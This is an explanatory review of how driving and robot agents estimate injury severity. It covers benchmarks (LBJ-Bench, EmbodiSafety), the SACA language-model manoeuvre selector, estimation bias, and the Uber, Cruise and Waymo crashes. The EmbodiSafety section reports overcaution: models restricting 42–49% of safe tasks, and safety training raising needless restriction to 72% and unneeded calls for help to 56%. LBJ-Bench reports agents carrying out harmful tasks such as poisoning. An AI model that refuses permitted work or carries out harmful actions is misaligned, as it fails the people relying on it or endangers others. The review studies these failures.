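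LBJ-Bench records only whether harm occurred, so damaged property and an injured child count equally. Still, the agents refused only 6.7% of the poisoning tasks, compared with 18.9% of the tasks that put only property at risk. Poisoning can kill a child, but the action itself, putting down a closed bottle, looks harmless. The agents may therefore have reacted more to how dangerous an action looked than to how bad its consequences could be, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

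Vision-language-action models almost never refrained from acting. Their harm rates were often low because they rarely completed the tasks. After further training on harmless tasks with similar objects, one of them, π0.5, became more capable and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

Doing nothing is the safe choice in all 91 hazardous scenes, but not when a car is about to hit someone. A model that refuses reliably in a kitchen may therefore still be unable to choose between braking and steering.

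### Knowing the risk but handling it badly

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of responses. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images showing a robot at work. In the sequence tasks, a model can carry on, refuse, ask a question, continue with safety constraints, recover from a mistake or call for human help. It must also explain the risk and describe its next action.

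The "constraints" response is the closest to an evasive decision, because the robot should act but has to change how it does so. For example, it might need to turn a knife's blade away from someone before handing it over. "Constraints" was the correct response in 162 of the image sequences.

GPT-6 Astra chose it in 114 of those cases and correctly identified the risk in 107 of them. In 29 of the 107 (27.1%), its proposed handling still failed because the next action was wrong or it left out more than half of the necessary constraints. It got everything right in 78 of the 162 cases (48%). Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better. Its handling failure rate was 20.2%, and it got everything right in 51% of cases.

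These are failures of planning rather than movement, because the models only wrote down what they would do. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 93% of a sample of image-sequence responses, so grading errors could account for part of the failure rate. The benchmark tests whether a model understands why something is dangerous, but does not require an estimate of how severe the injury would be.

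The models also restricted many safe tasks. On single images, GPT-6 Astra failed to simply carry on in 41.7% of the cases where it should have, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.2%. They wrongly carried on in only 6.5% and 4.6% of the cases that called for caution, respectively. This pattern is consistent with Claude being more cautious overall, but neither model separated safe from dangerous tasks well.

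Safety training made this problem worse in some cases. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples, which raised its overall score on the image sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. After training, the model never proceeded when caution was required, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 47.4%. It also called for human help in 55.6% of cases where the robot could have recovered on its own, up from 7.1%.

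Unnecessary caution may only slow a robot down when it is clearing a table. On a road, a model that overreacts can also injure people, because braking hard for a harmless object can cause a rear-end collision.

### A language model that chooses the manoeuvre

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SACA*, used a language model to choose the evasive action, a step the other tests leave out. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples based on more than 50 collision cases and connected it to a full-size electric car. The model chooses one of eight options: braking, steering left or right, steering either way while braking, drifting either way until the car is sideways, or not intervening.

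The language model does not look at the road. Other software gives it a text description of positions and speeds, predictions of what nearby vehicles will do, and a risk value for some obstacles. That value comes from

V(*x*) = min_*u* max_τ *h*(*x*_τ)

where *x* is the car's present state, *u* is a sequence of steering and braking commands, and *h* is zero or more whenever the car's state is unsafe. For each sequence, the formula takes the worst moment, and then it selects the sequence whose worst moment is least bad. The software rescales the result to between 0 and 1, using limits that the researchers set by hand.

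The risk value therefore measures how hard an obstacle is to avoid. A person and a concrete block of the same size in the same place would have the same value, although hitting them would have very different consequences. Any judgement about injury has to come from the language model's own reasoning, which selects a numbered manoeuvre without giving a probability of injury.

In the main test, the car approached a junction at 14 m/s while a simulated lorry crossed from the left and a pedestrian stood nearby. The model chose to drift to the right so that the lorry would hit the car's rear structure instead of the cabin. This is a sensible judgement of severity, since side impacts are usually worse for the occupants.

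The published reasoning also contains numerical errors. It changes the lorry's speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s and calculates the time to collision as 16 / 14 = 1.23 seconds, when the answer is 1.14. It then uses 1.3 seconds. The model rejected braking because it might not prevent the collision, but did not calculate the stopping distance. With the reported tyre grip, the car would need 11 to 13 metres to stop once the brakes were fully on, and the lorry was 16 metres ahead. Braking might have worked, depending on the delay before full braking and on whether the 16 metres was measured between the bumpers or the vehicles' centres.

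### Who grades the result

After each use of SACA, a second language model reviews the manoeuvre, estimates the loss from any collision and stores the case. SACA can then retrieve similar cases to guide later decisions. If the second model underestimates an injury, it could store a bad choice as a good example. The paper does not compare the model's estimates with real injuries.

For the experiments, the researchers calculated a collision loss by multiplying the impact energy by an injury rate of 0.41 for side collisions, 0.35 for frontal ones and 0.21 for rear-end ones. Turning a side impact into a rear-end one therefore halves the loss, as would reducing the relative speed by 28%. Like the energy scores described earlier, this loss does not depend on who gets hurt.

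| Method | Loss at the junction | Loss on a one-way road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert drivers | 2.36 | 0.49 |
| SACA without fine-tuning | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| SACA without risk values and predictions | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Full SACA | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning helped in both tests. At the junction, the risk values and predictions made little difference to the loss and mainly prevented unnecessary manoeuvres. They made a large difference to the loss on the one-way road, where the car could stop in time by braking. Each result comes from only ten trials, so the small differences may be due to chance.

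The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a planner that calculates the loss for all eight options and chooses the lowest. The researchers already had a loss formula, so they could have used this baseline to test whether the language model added anything. They argue that language models can also weigh legal, ethical and emotional considerations, but their experiments measured only collision losses and unnecessary manoeuvres.

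### Deciding before the emergency

SACA starts the language model 5.5 seconds before a predicted collision and needs its answer 1.3 seconds before the collision, so the model has 4.2 seconds to respond. Its answers took longer than that on average, 5.7 seconds at the junction and 5.3 on the one-way road, though the fastest took 3.7 and 3.5 seconds.

The performance results include only the runs that finished within 4.2 seconds, so the losses in the table measure SACA's performance when the model answers in time, not its average performance. If no suitable answer is ready, the car falls back on a rule-based emergency manoeuvre.

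To save time, SACA predicts three possible versions of the emergency and searches its memory for similar cases. If the match is better than 90%, it reuses the stored manoeuvre. If the match is between 70% and 90%, it runs a safety check before reusing the manoeuvre. It queries the language model only if the match is below 70%. This could work for a lorry that is visible from far away, but not for a child who steps out from between parked cars.

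Faster models could reduce the delay. Hansen and Xu say Gemini Robotics ER 2 responds in under a second when it searches video for a critical moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, although its answers are off by 0.96 seconds on average. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including transportation.

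## How errors in severity change the chosen action

Every estimate described so far contains some error, but many errors don't change which action the agent chooses. An error matters when it changes which action looks least harmful, or when the planner weighs injury against something else, such as delay.

### When an error flips the choice

Suppose action A truly causes less expected harm than action B, and call the two harms H_A and H_B. The planner's estimates are k_A H_A and k_B H_B, where a factor of 1 means no error and a factor of 2 means that it doubles the harm. It correctly chooses A as long as

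k_A H_A < k_B H_B

Dividing both sides by k_B H_A gives

k_A / k_B < H_B / H_A

The planner chooses the more harmful action once the ratio of the error factors exceeds the true ratio of the harms. If the two factors are equal, their ratio is 1 and the planner chooses correctly, however large the error.

In the earlier example of braking or steering, suppose the swerve has a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian. Braking then causes 0.096 expected serious injuries and steering 0.053, a ratio of 1.8. The planner will correctly choose to steer unless it overstates the harm of steering relative to braking by a factor of more than 1.8.

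Expected harm is a sum, so an error in only one part has to be larger than an error in the whole sum to change the planner's choice. The planner would have to overstate the risk to the car's occupant almost fivefold, or the risk to a pedestrian hit during the swerve about twofold.

Multiplying every injury risk by the same factor can change the chosen action when the planner also weighs delay or comfort. Suppose slowing down past a row of parked cars prevents one serious injury per million passes, and the designers would accept the delay only if it prevented at least two. The car should then keep its speed, but if it overstates every injury risk threefold, it will calculate three prevented injuries per million and slow down. If the planner has a maximum acceptable risk, doubling every risk estimate has the same effect as halving that maximum.

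An error in severity that changes the chosen action doesn't always add much harm. The extra harm can't exceed the amount by which the planner underestimated the harm from the action it chose plus the amount by which it overestimated the harm from the better one. If the swerve has a 20% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 2% error in severity can change the choice, but the wrong action causes fewer than two extra serious injuries per 1,000 emergencies.

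### Changing one input at a time

The table changes one input of the example at a time, using Monfort and Mueller's formula for the pedestrian and Wang's frontal curve for one occupant. The last column shows how far the car can move sideways before it reaches the pedestrian. The second row assumes that a slippery road weakens braking and steering equally.

| Change | Impact speed if braking | Risk if braking | Steer if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below | Sideways movement |
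|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 km/h | 9.6% | 20% | 1.2 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 7 | 33 km/h | 17.6% | 40% | 0.8 m |
| Pedestrian 3 m nearer | 33 km/h | 17.4% | 39% | 0.5 m |
| Car 10% faster | 34 km/h | 18.2% | 34% | 0.8 m |
| Rigid pole instead of parked car | 23 km/h | 9.6% | Never | 1.2 m |

Each of the first three changes nearly doubles the risk from braking. If the swerve has a 30% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a planner that overlooks one of these changes will brake when it should steer. The error doesn't affect the choice at 10%, where the planner should steer with or without the change, or at 50%, where it should brake either way.

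That comparison holds the chance of hitting the pedestrian fixed, but the same changes also leave less room to swerve. The car needs to move about 1.15 metres sideways to clear a pedestrian in the middle of its path. On a slippery road, at the higher speed or with the pedestrian nearer, it can't move that far in time. Braking has become more dangerous, but it is still the better choice unless the pedestrian gets out of the way.

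If the pedestrian is half a metre further from the swerve, the car needs to move only 0.65 metres. It can still do this on the slippery road or at the higher speed, with less than 20 centimetres to spare. It can't if the pedestrian is 3 metres nearer, and a planner that misjudges that distance would steer, expecting half a metre of clearance, and hit the pedestrian at about 50 km/h. The pedestrian's risk would be 41%, compared with 17% if the car had braked.

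An error in the car's speed doesn't cancel out when the planner compares braking with swerving, even though both actions start from the same speed. Driving 10% faster multiplies the pedestrian's risk by 1.9 if the car brakes, but by only 1.2 if it swerves and hits them, so a planner that overestimates the car's speed will choose to swerve too often.

The pole has the largest effect, doubling the occupant's delta-v from 25 to 50 km/h and raising their risk of serious injury from 1.1% to 12.5%. That risk is higher than the pedestrian's risk if the car brakes, so steering is worse even if the swerve is certain to miss the pedestrian. An agent that mistakes a pole for a parked car is therefore wrong whenever it steers in this example, unless the car is driverless and empty. An empty car should steer if its chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 23%, whichever object it will hit.

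### Why the chosen action looks safer than it is

When estimates of harm contain random errors, a planner that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

Suppose two actions both have a true expected harm of 0.10. The planner's estimates *X* and *Y* have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.03. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

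min(*X*, *Y*) = (*X* + *Y*) / 2 − |*X* − *Y*| / 2

The first term averages 0.10. The difference *X* − *Y* has a standard deviation of σ√2, so |*X* − *Y*| averages 2σ/√π. Subtracting half of that, σ/√π or 0.017, from 0.10 gives an average estimate of about 0.083 for the chosen action.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to do worse than estimated. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too favourable by 0.85 on average.

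The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimation error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.07. A planner whose harm estimates have an error standard deviation of 0.03 might face the first case when choosing among three actions with true harms of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13. It would underestimate the harm of its chosen action by about 0.016 on average.

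The bias grows with the number of options. With 50 equally harmful paths and independent errors, the lowest estimate would be about 2.25 standard deviations too low, so a true harm of 0.10 would be estimated as 0.03. The bias is smaller in real planners because neighbouring paths share most of their errors. For two paths whose errors have correlation ρ, the bias is σ√((1 − ρ)/π). At ρ = 0.9, the bias in the two-action example falls from 0.017 to 0.005.

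When all the estimates are equally noisy, the action with the lowest estimate is still the best guess at the safest one, so the estimate's downward bias does not make the planner choose badly. But if the planner has a fixed maximum acceptable risk, the bias leads it to accept more danger than its designers intended.

Unequal noise can change which action the planner chooses, and a swerve is usually harder to predict than braking in a straight line. Suppose both actions again have a true harm of 0.10, but the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.01 for braking and 0.05 for swerving. The planner will choose each action half of the time. Its estimate for the chosen action averages 0.098 when it brakes, close to the true value, but only 0.061 when it swerves.

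Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. If the harm of such actions averages *m* with a standard deviation of τ, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − *m*)

The noisier the estimate, the closer this adjustment moves it to the average. Suppose *m* is 0.10 and τ is 0.03, and the planner estimates a harm of 0.08 for braking and 0.06 for swerving, with the same noise levels as before. Swerving has the lower raw estimate, but the adjusted estimates are 0.082 for braking and 0.089 for swerving, so the planner should brake. The result depends on *m* and τ, which engineers would have to estimate from many similar emergencies.

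The same bias affects engineers who test many versions of a planner and keep the one with the best score. They can avoid it by choosing a version with one set of simulated crashes and measuring its performance on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for this bias in economics, reports that a related method called cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, and that resampling methods often have low errors when the differences are moderate.

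### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's final report, the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. The system also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

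Uber's car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator was looking down, and the system gave no alert when the second began.

After that second, the car would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to apply maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

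Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when it recognised the emergency. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, Dr Humphreys similarly calculated that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph.

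For an average pedestrian and vehicle, Monfort and Mueller's formulas give a 30% risk of death and an 80% risk of serious injury at 39 mph, compared with 2% and 28% at 23 mph. Uber's rule depended only on whether braking could prevent the collision, so this difference did not affect the chosen action.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off in automated mode. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming this braking was on and the sensors were ideal. In 17 of them, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

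### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked only a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped for a moment, then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's collision detection system graded severity by the likelihood of injury and used the grade to choose what the car did next, according to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The grade depended partly on the type of object and where it hit the car.

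Just before impact, the lidar sensors the system relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept the car's position as a stopping place. The car reached 7.7 mph as it pulled over and stopped only after one wheel turned differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault. Cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as a person.

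When choosing a response, Cruise's system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so uncertainty about whether the woman was a pedestrian did not cause the second movement. The system was wrong about where she was, and its cautious default could not correct that error.

Moving after a collision can prevent a second crash, but it can also severely injure someone under the car. Suppose staying put adds 0.001 expected serious injuries because another vehicle might hit the car, and moving has a 50% chance of seriously injuring anyone underneath. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is there is below 0.2%. Here, a small error about a person's position matters far more than an error in the injury curve.

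Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 systems, estimates that a collision involving the recalled fault and a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. With the new software, the car would have remained stationary in the crash that prompted the recall.

### Waymo's utility pole, 2024

Of the three collisions, only the Phoenix one described earlier has a company account that mentions a score for potential damage. Waymo's filing lists that score as one of four conditions that all had to be true for the collision to happen, so a hard road edge on the map could also have prevented it. The filing leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank.

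The car was travelling at 8 mph, according to a copy of the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. If the pole was rigid, Wang's frontal curve gives an occupant a 0.3% risk of serious injury at that speed and a 5% risk at 25 mph, although the curve is weak for slow crashes and poles. The car was empty, but the same wrong score could do much more harm in a faster car with passengers.

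*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a critique of the recall, notes that the filing does not explain how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The critique suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem arose when it tried to pull over in an area the map showed as safe. Tests of ordinary driving may therefore never have exposed the wrong score.

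A damage score is presumably useful, because a car that treated every plastic bag as a solid object would stop constantly. A score that is too low makes the car hit things it should avoid, and one that is too high makes it brake or swerve for harmless ones.

### Separating severity errors from other errors

Engineers can find out which part of a system failed by replacing one part's output with the correct value and running the emergency again. If the car then acts well, that error changed the outcome. If it still acts badly, they can correct the next part. The test does not always identify a single cause, because several errors may each have been decisive.

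| Incident | Perception or map | Severity estimate | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Changed her classification and lost her earlier path | Did not affect the braking rule | Delayed braking and did not brake hard for an unavoidable collision |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Misread the impact location; wrong lane edge on the map | Chose a milder response because of the misread location | Pulled over after what it recorded as a side impact |
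| Waymo, Phoenix | No hard edge on the map | Damage score too low | Kept the pole in the intended path |

After the Tempe crash, Uber simulated it with its September 2018 software, which had better classification and path prediction and new braking rules. The software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking more than four seconds before impact, and avoided her. The test shows that the changes would have worked together, but it doesn't separate their effects. The estimate of a 23 mph impact isolates the effect of the braking rule and its limits. It suggests that changing them would have made the crash much less severe even with the original perception errors.

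In the Cruise crash, correcting the impact location would have triggered an emergency stop, and correcting the map might also have kept the car where it was. A more accurate injury curve would not have helped, because the system would still have applied it to a side impact.

The Waymo case is the closest of the three to a pure severity error, but it is unclear from the filing why the score was too low. The software might have identified the pole correctly and underestimated the damage, which would be a pure severity error, or it might have misidentified the pole.

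Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The earlier comparison of actions under low and high injury risks also works for other uncertain inputs, such as the road's grip. Each time the planner changes the input, it should use the same value for every action. If it uses each action's own worst case, it may compare braking on a slippery road with steering on a dry one.

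Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, and the planner can't determine whether the object beside the lane is a parked car or a pole. Swerving causes 0.053 expected serious injuries if the object is a car and 0.167 if it is a pole, compared with 0.096 for braking. A planner that minimises expected serious injuries should swerve if the chance of a pole is below 38%.

A planner that minimises the worst possible harm would brake even if a pole were very unlikely. Braking protects the occupant if the object is a pole, but causes about four extra serious injuries per 100 emergencies in which it is a parked car. Minimising average harm is therefore better if the planner has a trustworthy probability that the object is a pole. Minimising the worst case is easier to defend when the planner has no such probability, as with an object unlike anything in its training data.

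Ranges also take time to compute. Three possible values for grip and three for the pedestrian's position mean nine evaluations of every path.

### Cautious defaults

Designers can also build caution into the estimates, as Tolksdorf and colleagues do with their slightly oversized vehicle outlines.

This caution affects some actions more than others. If braking will certainly hit the pedestrian, the probability is already 100% and a larger outline can't raise it, but a swerve that narrowly misses the pedestrian will look more dangerous. If the larger outline raises the swerve's estimated chance of hitting the pedestrian from 15% to 25%, the planner in the example will switch from steering to braking, even though steering is better. A cautious estimate of collision probability therefore favors staying in the lane, and designers should check that they want this effect.

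Other defaults treat unknown objects as rigid or assume that they might be people. These defaults cause unnecessary braking, which can injure people in the vehicles behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 cars that could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached quickly from behind. The company identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might have involved this problem. It disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

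Uber's concern about false alarms was therefore reasonable, but holding back all hard braking was a harmful way to address it. After the crash, the company removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of unavoidable collisions. It told the NTSB that these changes had not caused more false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph. That may not hold at 45 mph, where the car has to react to objects farther away and harder to identify.

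### A margin before leaving the lane

A planner could leave its lane only when the estimated harm from swerving is clearly lower than that from braking, for example less than half. Swerving would then still be the right choice if the planner had underestimated its harm relative to braking by up to a factor of two.

Under this rule, the car in the example steers only if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 9%, rather than 20%. If the true chance is 10%, the car will brake and cause 0.096 expected serious injuries, whereas steering would cause 0.053. The margin prevents some bad swerves, but it also rejects some that would reduce expected injuries.

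There are two reasons to use a margin. Severity estimates are usually noisier for swerves, so a planner is more likely to choose one by mistake, and a swerve can endanger someone who was previously safe. The Bayesian adjustment handles the first problem more precisely, because its penalty for noise shrinks as the estimate improves, but a fixed margin is simpler to test and explain.

### Slowing down earlier

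Approaching more slowly reduces the number of difficult choices. If the car in the example had been travelling at 40 km/h instead of 50, it would have stopped almost 3 metres before the pedestrian. It would also have coped much better with errors in the inputs:

| Change | Result from 50 km/h | Result from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hits at 23 km/h | Stops |
| Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 7 | Hits at 33 km/h | Hits at 9 km/h |
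| Pedestrian 3 m nearer | Hits at 33 km/h | Hits at 5 km/h |
| Car 10% faster | Hits at 34 km/h | Stops |

On the slippery road, the pedestrian's risk of serious injury falls from 17.6% to about 4%. That leaves little reason to swerve, so the planner doesn't need to distinguish whether the object beside the lane is a car or a pole.

Driving at the lower speed adds 1.8 seconds to every 100 metres. The car is delayed every time it passes a place where someone might step out, and almost every time nobody does. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the actual size of the risk, so a planner that overstates every injury by the same factor will slow down too often, even if it always chooses correctly between braking and steering.

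## Checking severity estimates against real crashes

Simulations can't show whether an agent estimates injury risk accurately, because a formula produces the injuries in them. Checking this requires comparing the agent's estimates with what happened to people in real collisions.

### The test, step by step

1. Fix the outcome before looking at any data. For example, count a person as seriously injured if medical records give them a MAIS of 3 or more.
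2. Store the agent's predicted risk before anyone knows the outcome, along with the impact speed and angle that it expected.
3. Sort the collisions into groups by predicted risk, such as 0–5%, 5–15% and so on.
4. In each group, compare the average prediction with the share of people who had a serious injury.
5. Score calibration and ranking separately.

Injury outcomes should come from medical records because police records are less reliable. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites research showing that police injury codes are a poor substitute for the severity that in-depth investigators record, and that police files miss some injured people. If the missing people mostly had light injuries, the observed share of serious injuries will be too high, and a well-calibrated agent will seem to underestimate the danger.

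Storing the expected impact speed helps engineers find the source of an error. They can enter the measured speed into the same injury curve and repeat the comparison. If the risks now match the injuries, the curve is fine and the agent mispredicted the impact speed.

A common overall score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a serious injury and 0 otherwise:

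Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Suppose half of the collisions carry a true risk of 2% and the other half 18%. Three agents would score as follows, with ranking measured by the area under the curve:

| Agent's predictions for the two halves | Ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 2% and 18% | 0.72 | 0.084 |
| 4% and 36% | 0.72 | 0.100 |

Doubling every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged but gives a worse Brier score than predicting the same risk for every collision. Differences in Brier score are small because most of the score comes from chance, so testers should also plot predicted against observed risk for each group.

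Rafe and Das found this combination of good ranking and poor calibration in Jev, a model that answers fixed questions about police crash narratives and gives a probability for each answer. Jev's probabilities overstated how common the events were, and adjusting them with human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Of two large language models tested on the same narratives, only one was miscalibrated, so testers need to check each model. The human labels recorded what the police officer wrote, not what happened in the crash.

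Jev also gives its probabilities to only two decimal places, which is too coarse for rare events. NHTSA's rear-end curve puts an occupant's risk at 0.5% for a delta-v of 25 km/h, which an agent with the same limitation would have to round to 0% or 1%.

### How many collisions the test needs

Suppose an agent predicts a 10% risk for a group of collisions and the true rate is 15%. The number of collisions needed to detect the difference is approximately

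n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ the true one. The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a correct prediction to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the error.

| Predicted risk | True risk | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 85 |
| 10% | 15% | about 315 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 3,500 |

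If a predicted serious-injury rate of 10% is correct, 315 collisions should produce about 32 serious injuries. The tester would reject the prediction if there were 42 or more, or 21 or fewer. If the true rate were 15%, the tester would still fail to reject the prediction one time in five. The 315 collisions also cover only one risk group, so checking the whole range of risk would take several times as many.

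A fleet of automated cars rarely has a serious collision. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019, Waymo's cars had no collision with a serious injury risk of 10% or more for anyone involved. It also cites estimates that showing an effect on fatal collisions would take over 10 billion miles of driving in the US. A real crash also shows the outcome of only the action taken. For both reasons, developers reconstruct crashes that human drivers had and simulate their own software in them.

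### Waymo in 72 fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in Chandler, Arizona, requested the records of all fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. They reconstructed the movements in 72 crashes, mainly from police reports, and replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash, and it avoided every collision. These simulations mostly test whether the software avoids the original driver's mistake. The other 39 come closer to testing an evasive decision, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It prevented 82% of those collisions and lowered the risk of serious injury in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

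Each simulation ran only once. The researchers did not vary the reconstructed speeds and positions to allow for errors in the police reports, and they warn that the software's performance could vary too. If a vehicle had reached the junction half a second earlier, a near miss might have become a collision, or the reverse.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the original drivers were drunk or otherwise impaired, so outperforming them is a weak test of the software. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON's response time depends on how the situation develops, and a second model determines how it brakes and steers. NIEON is more consistent than any human driver because it never looks away.

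The comparison covers 16 conflicts, situations in which the Waymo car had to brake or steer urgently to avoid a collision. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions. NIEON prevented 10 and made five of the other six less severe. Compared with the original crashes, the software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%. The software left less than half as much risk as NIEON, but a difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance.

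NIEON starts each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison leaves out everything the car did beforehand. The software prevented 32 of the 39 collisions in the earlier study, but only 12 of those are among the 16 conflicts. In the other 20, it seems to have avoided the emergency altogether through ordinary careful driving. The comparison doesn't show whether a careful human would also have avoided those 20 emergencies, or some of the 16 that the Waymo car entered.

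Both studies calculate injury risk from a curve that rises with speed. The 93% and 84% figures would stay the same if the curve overstated every risk by the same factor, but they would change if it rose too steeply or too gently. The simulations can't reveal such an error because they contain no observed injuries to compare with the estimates.

Waymo employees also ran both studies, using the company's software and its model of a human driver. Outsiders could check the reconstructions against the police reports, but they would need the software to repeat the tests. Waymo considers adding every crash it learns about to its larger collection of test scenarios. If engineers have since used these 72 crashes to improve the software, good results in them are weaker evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

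### Injury risk from dashboard cameras

Video of real collisions requires less guesswork than police reports. *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, another Waymo study, by Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, used dashboard cameras in human-driven vehicles in Los Angeles. The vehicles hit pedestrians 42 times in about 66 million miles on city streets and other local roads.

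The researchers worked out each impact speed by combining GPS readings with an accelerometer and matching the result to the video. They then applied a curve based on Lübbe and colleagues' German data, averaged over the ages of US pedestrians aged 15 and over:

*p*(AIS 3+) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.257 − 0.073*v*))

where *v* is the impact speed in km/h. For contacts with the side of the vehicle, they divided the speed by 1.5, because such a contact transfers less of the vehicle's motion to the pedestrian.

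The impact speeds ranged from 1.5 to 38 mph, and the estimated risk of an AIS 3+ injury ranged from under 2% to about 55%. The 42 risks add up to about three expected serious injuries, or one every 20 million miles. Only five of the 42 collisions, recorded over 66 million miles, had a risk above 10%. At that rate, collecting 315 such collisions would take over 4 billion miles.

Campolettano and colleagues propose using the summed risk as an early sign of how safe a fleet is. One collision with a 50% risk counts as much as five with a 10% risk each, so operators can learn from dangerous impacts even when the pedestrian happened to escape serious injury. This is a sensible way to compare two fleets if the risk curve is accurate.

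The study couldn't test the curve because it had no medical outcomes. Even with those outcomes, 42 collisions would be too few. If three serious injuries were expected, any count from one to five would fit the predictions comfortably. At 20 mph, this curve gives a risk of 13% and Monfort and Mueller's percentages give 18%. Distinguishing between them would take almost 400 collisions at that speed.

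The individual estimates also have weaknesses. The video had only four frames per second, and the researchers used the speed at the last frame before contact. A car braking at 7 m/s² could slow by another 4 mph between that frame and the impact, so the method may overstate the impact speed when the driver braked hardest. The formula also gives a 1.4% risk at zero speed, which adds up to 0.6 serious injuries across 42 collisions, about a fifth of the total. The German data include only pedestrians with a suspected injury, which probably explains why the formula's risk starts too high.

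Campolettano and colleagues mention that in Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury was often below 25%. Estimates this low could still be correct, because moderate impacts are much more common than extreme ones, so a small risk in each can account for many deaths. A sample of fatal crashes can't show whether the estimates were right, because it leaves out similar crashes that people survived.

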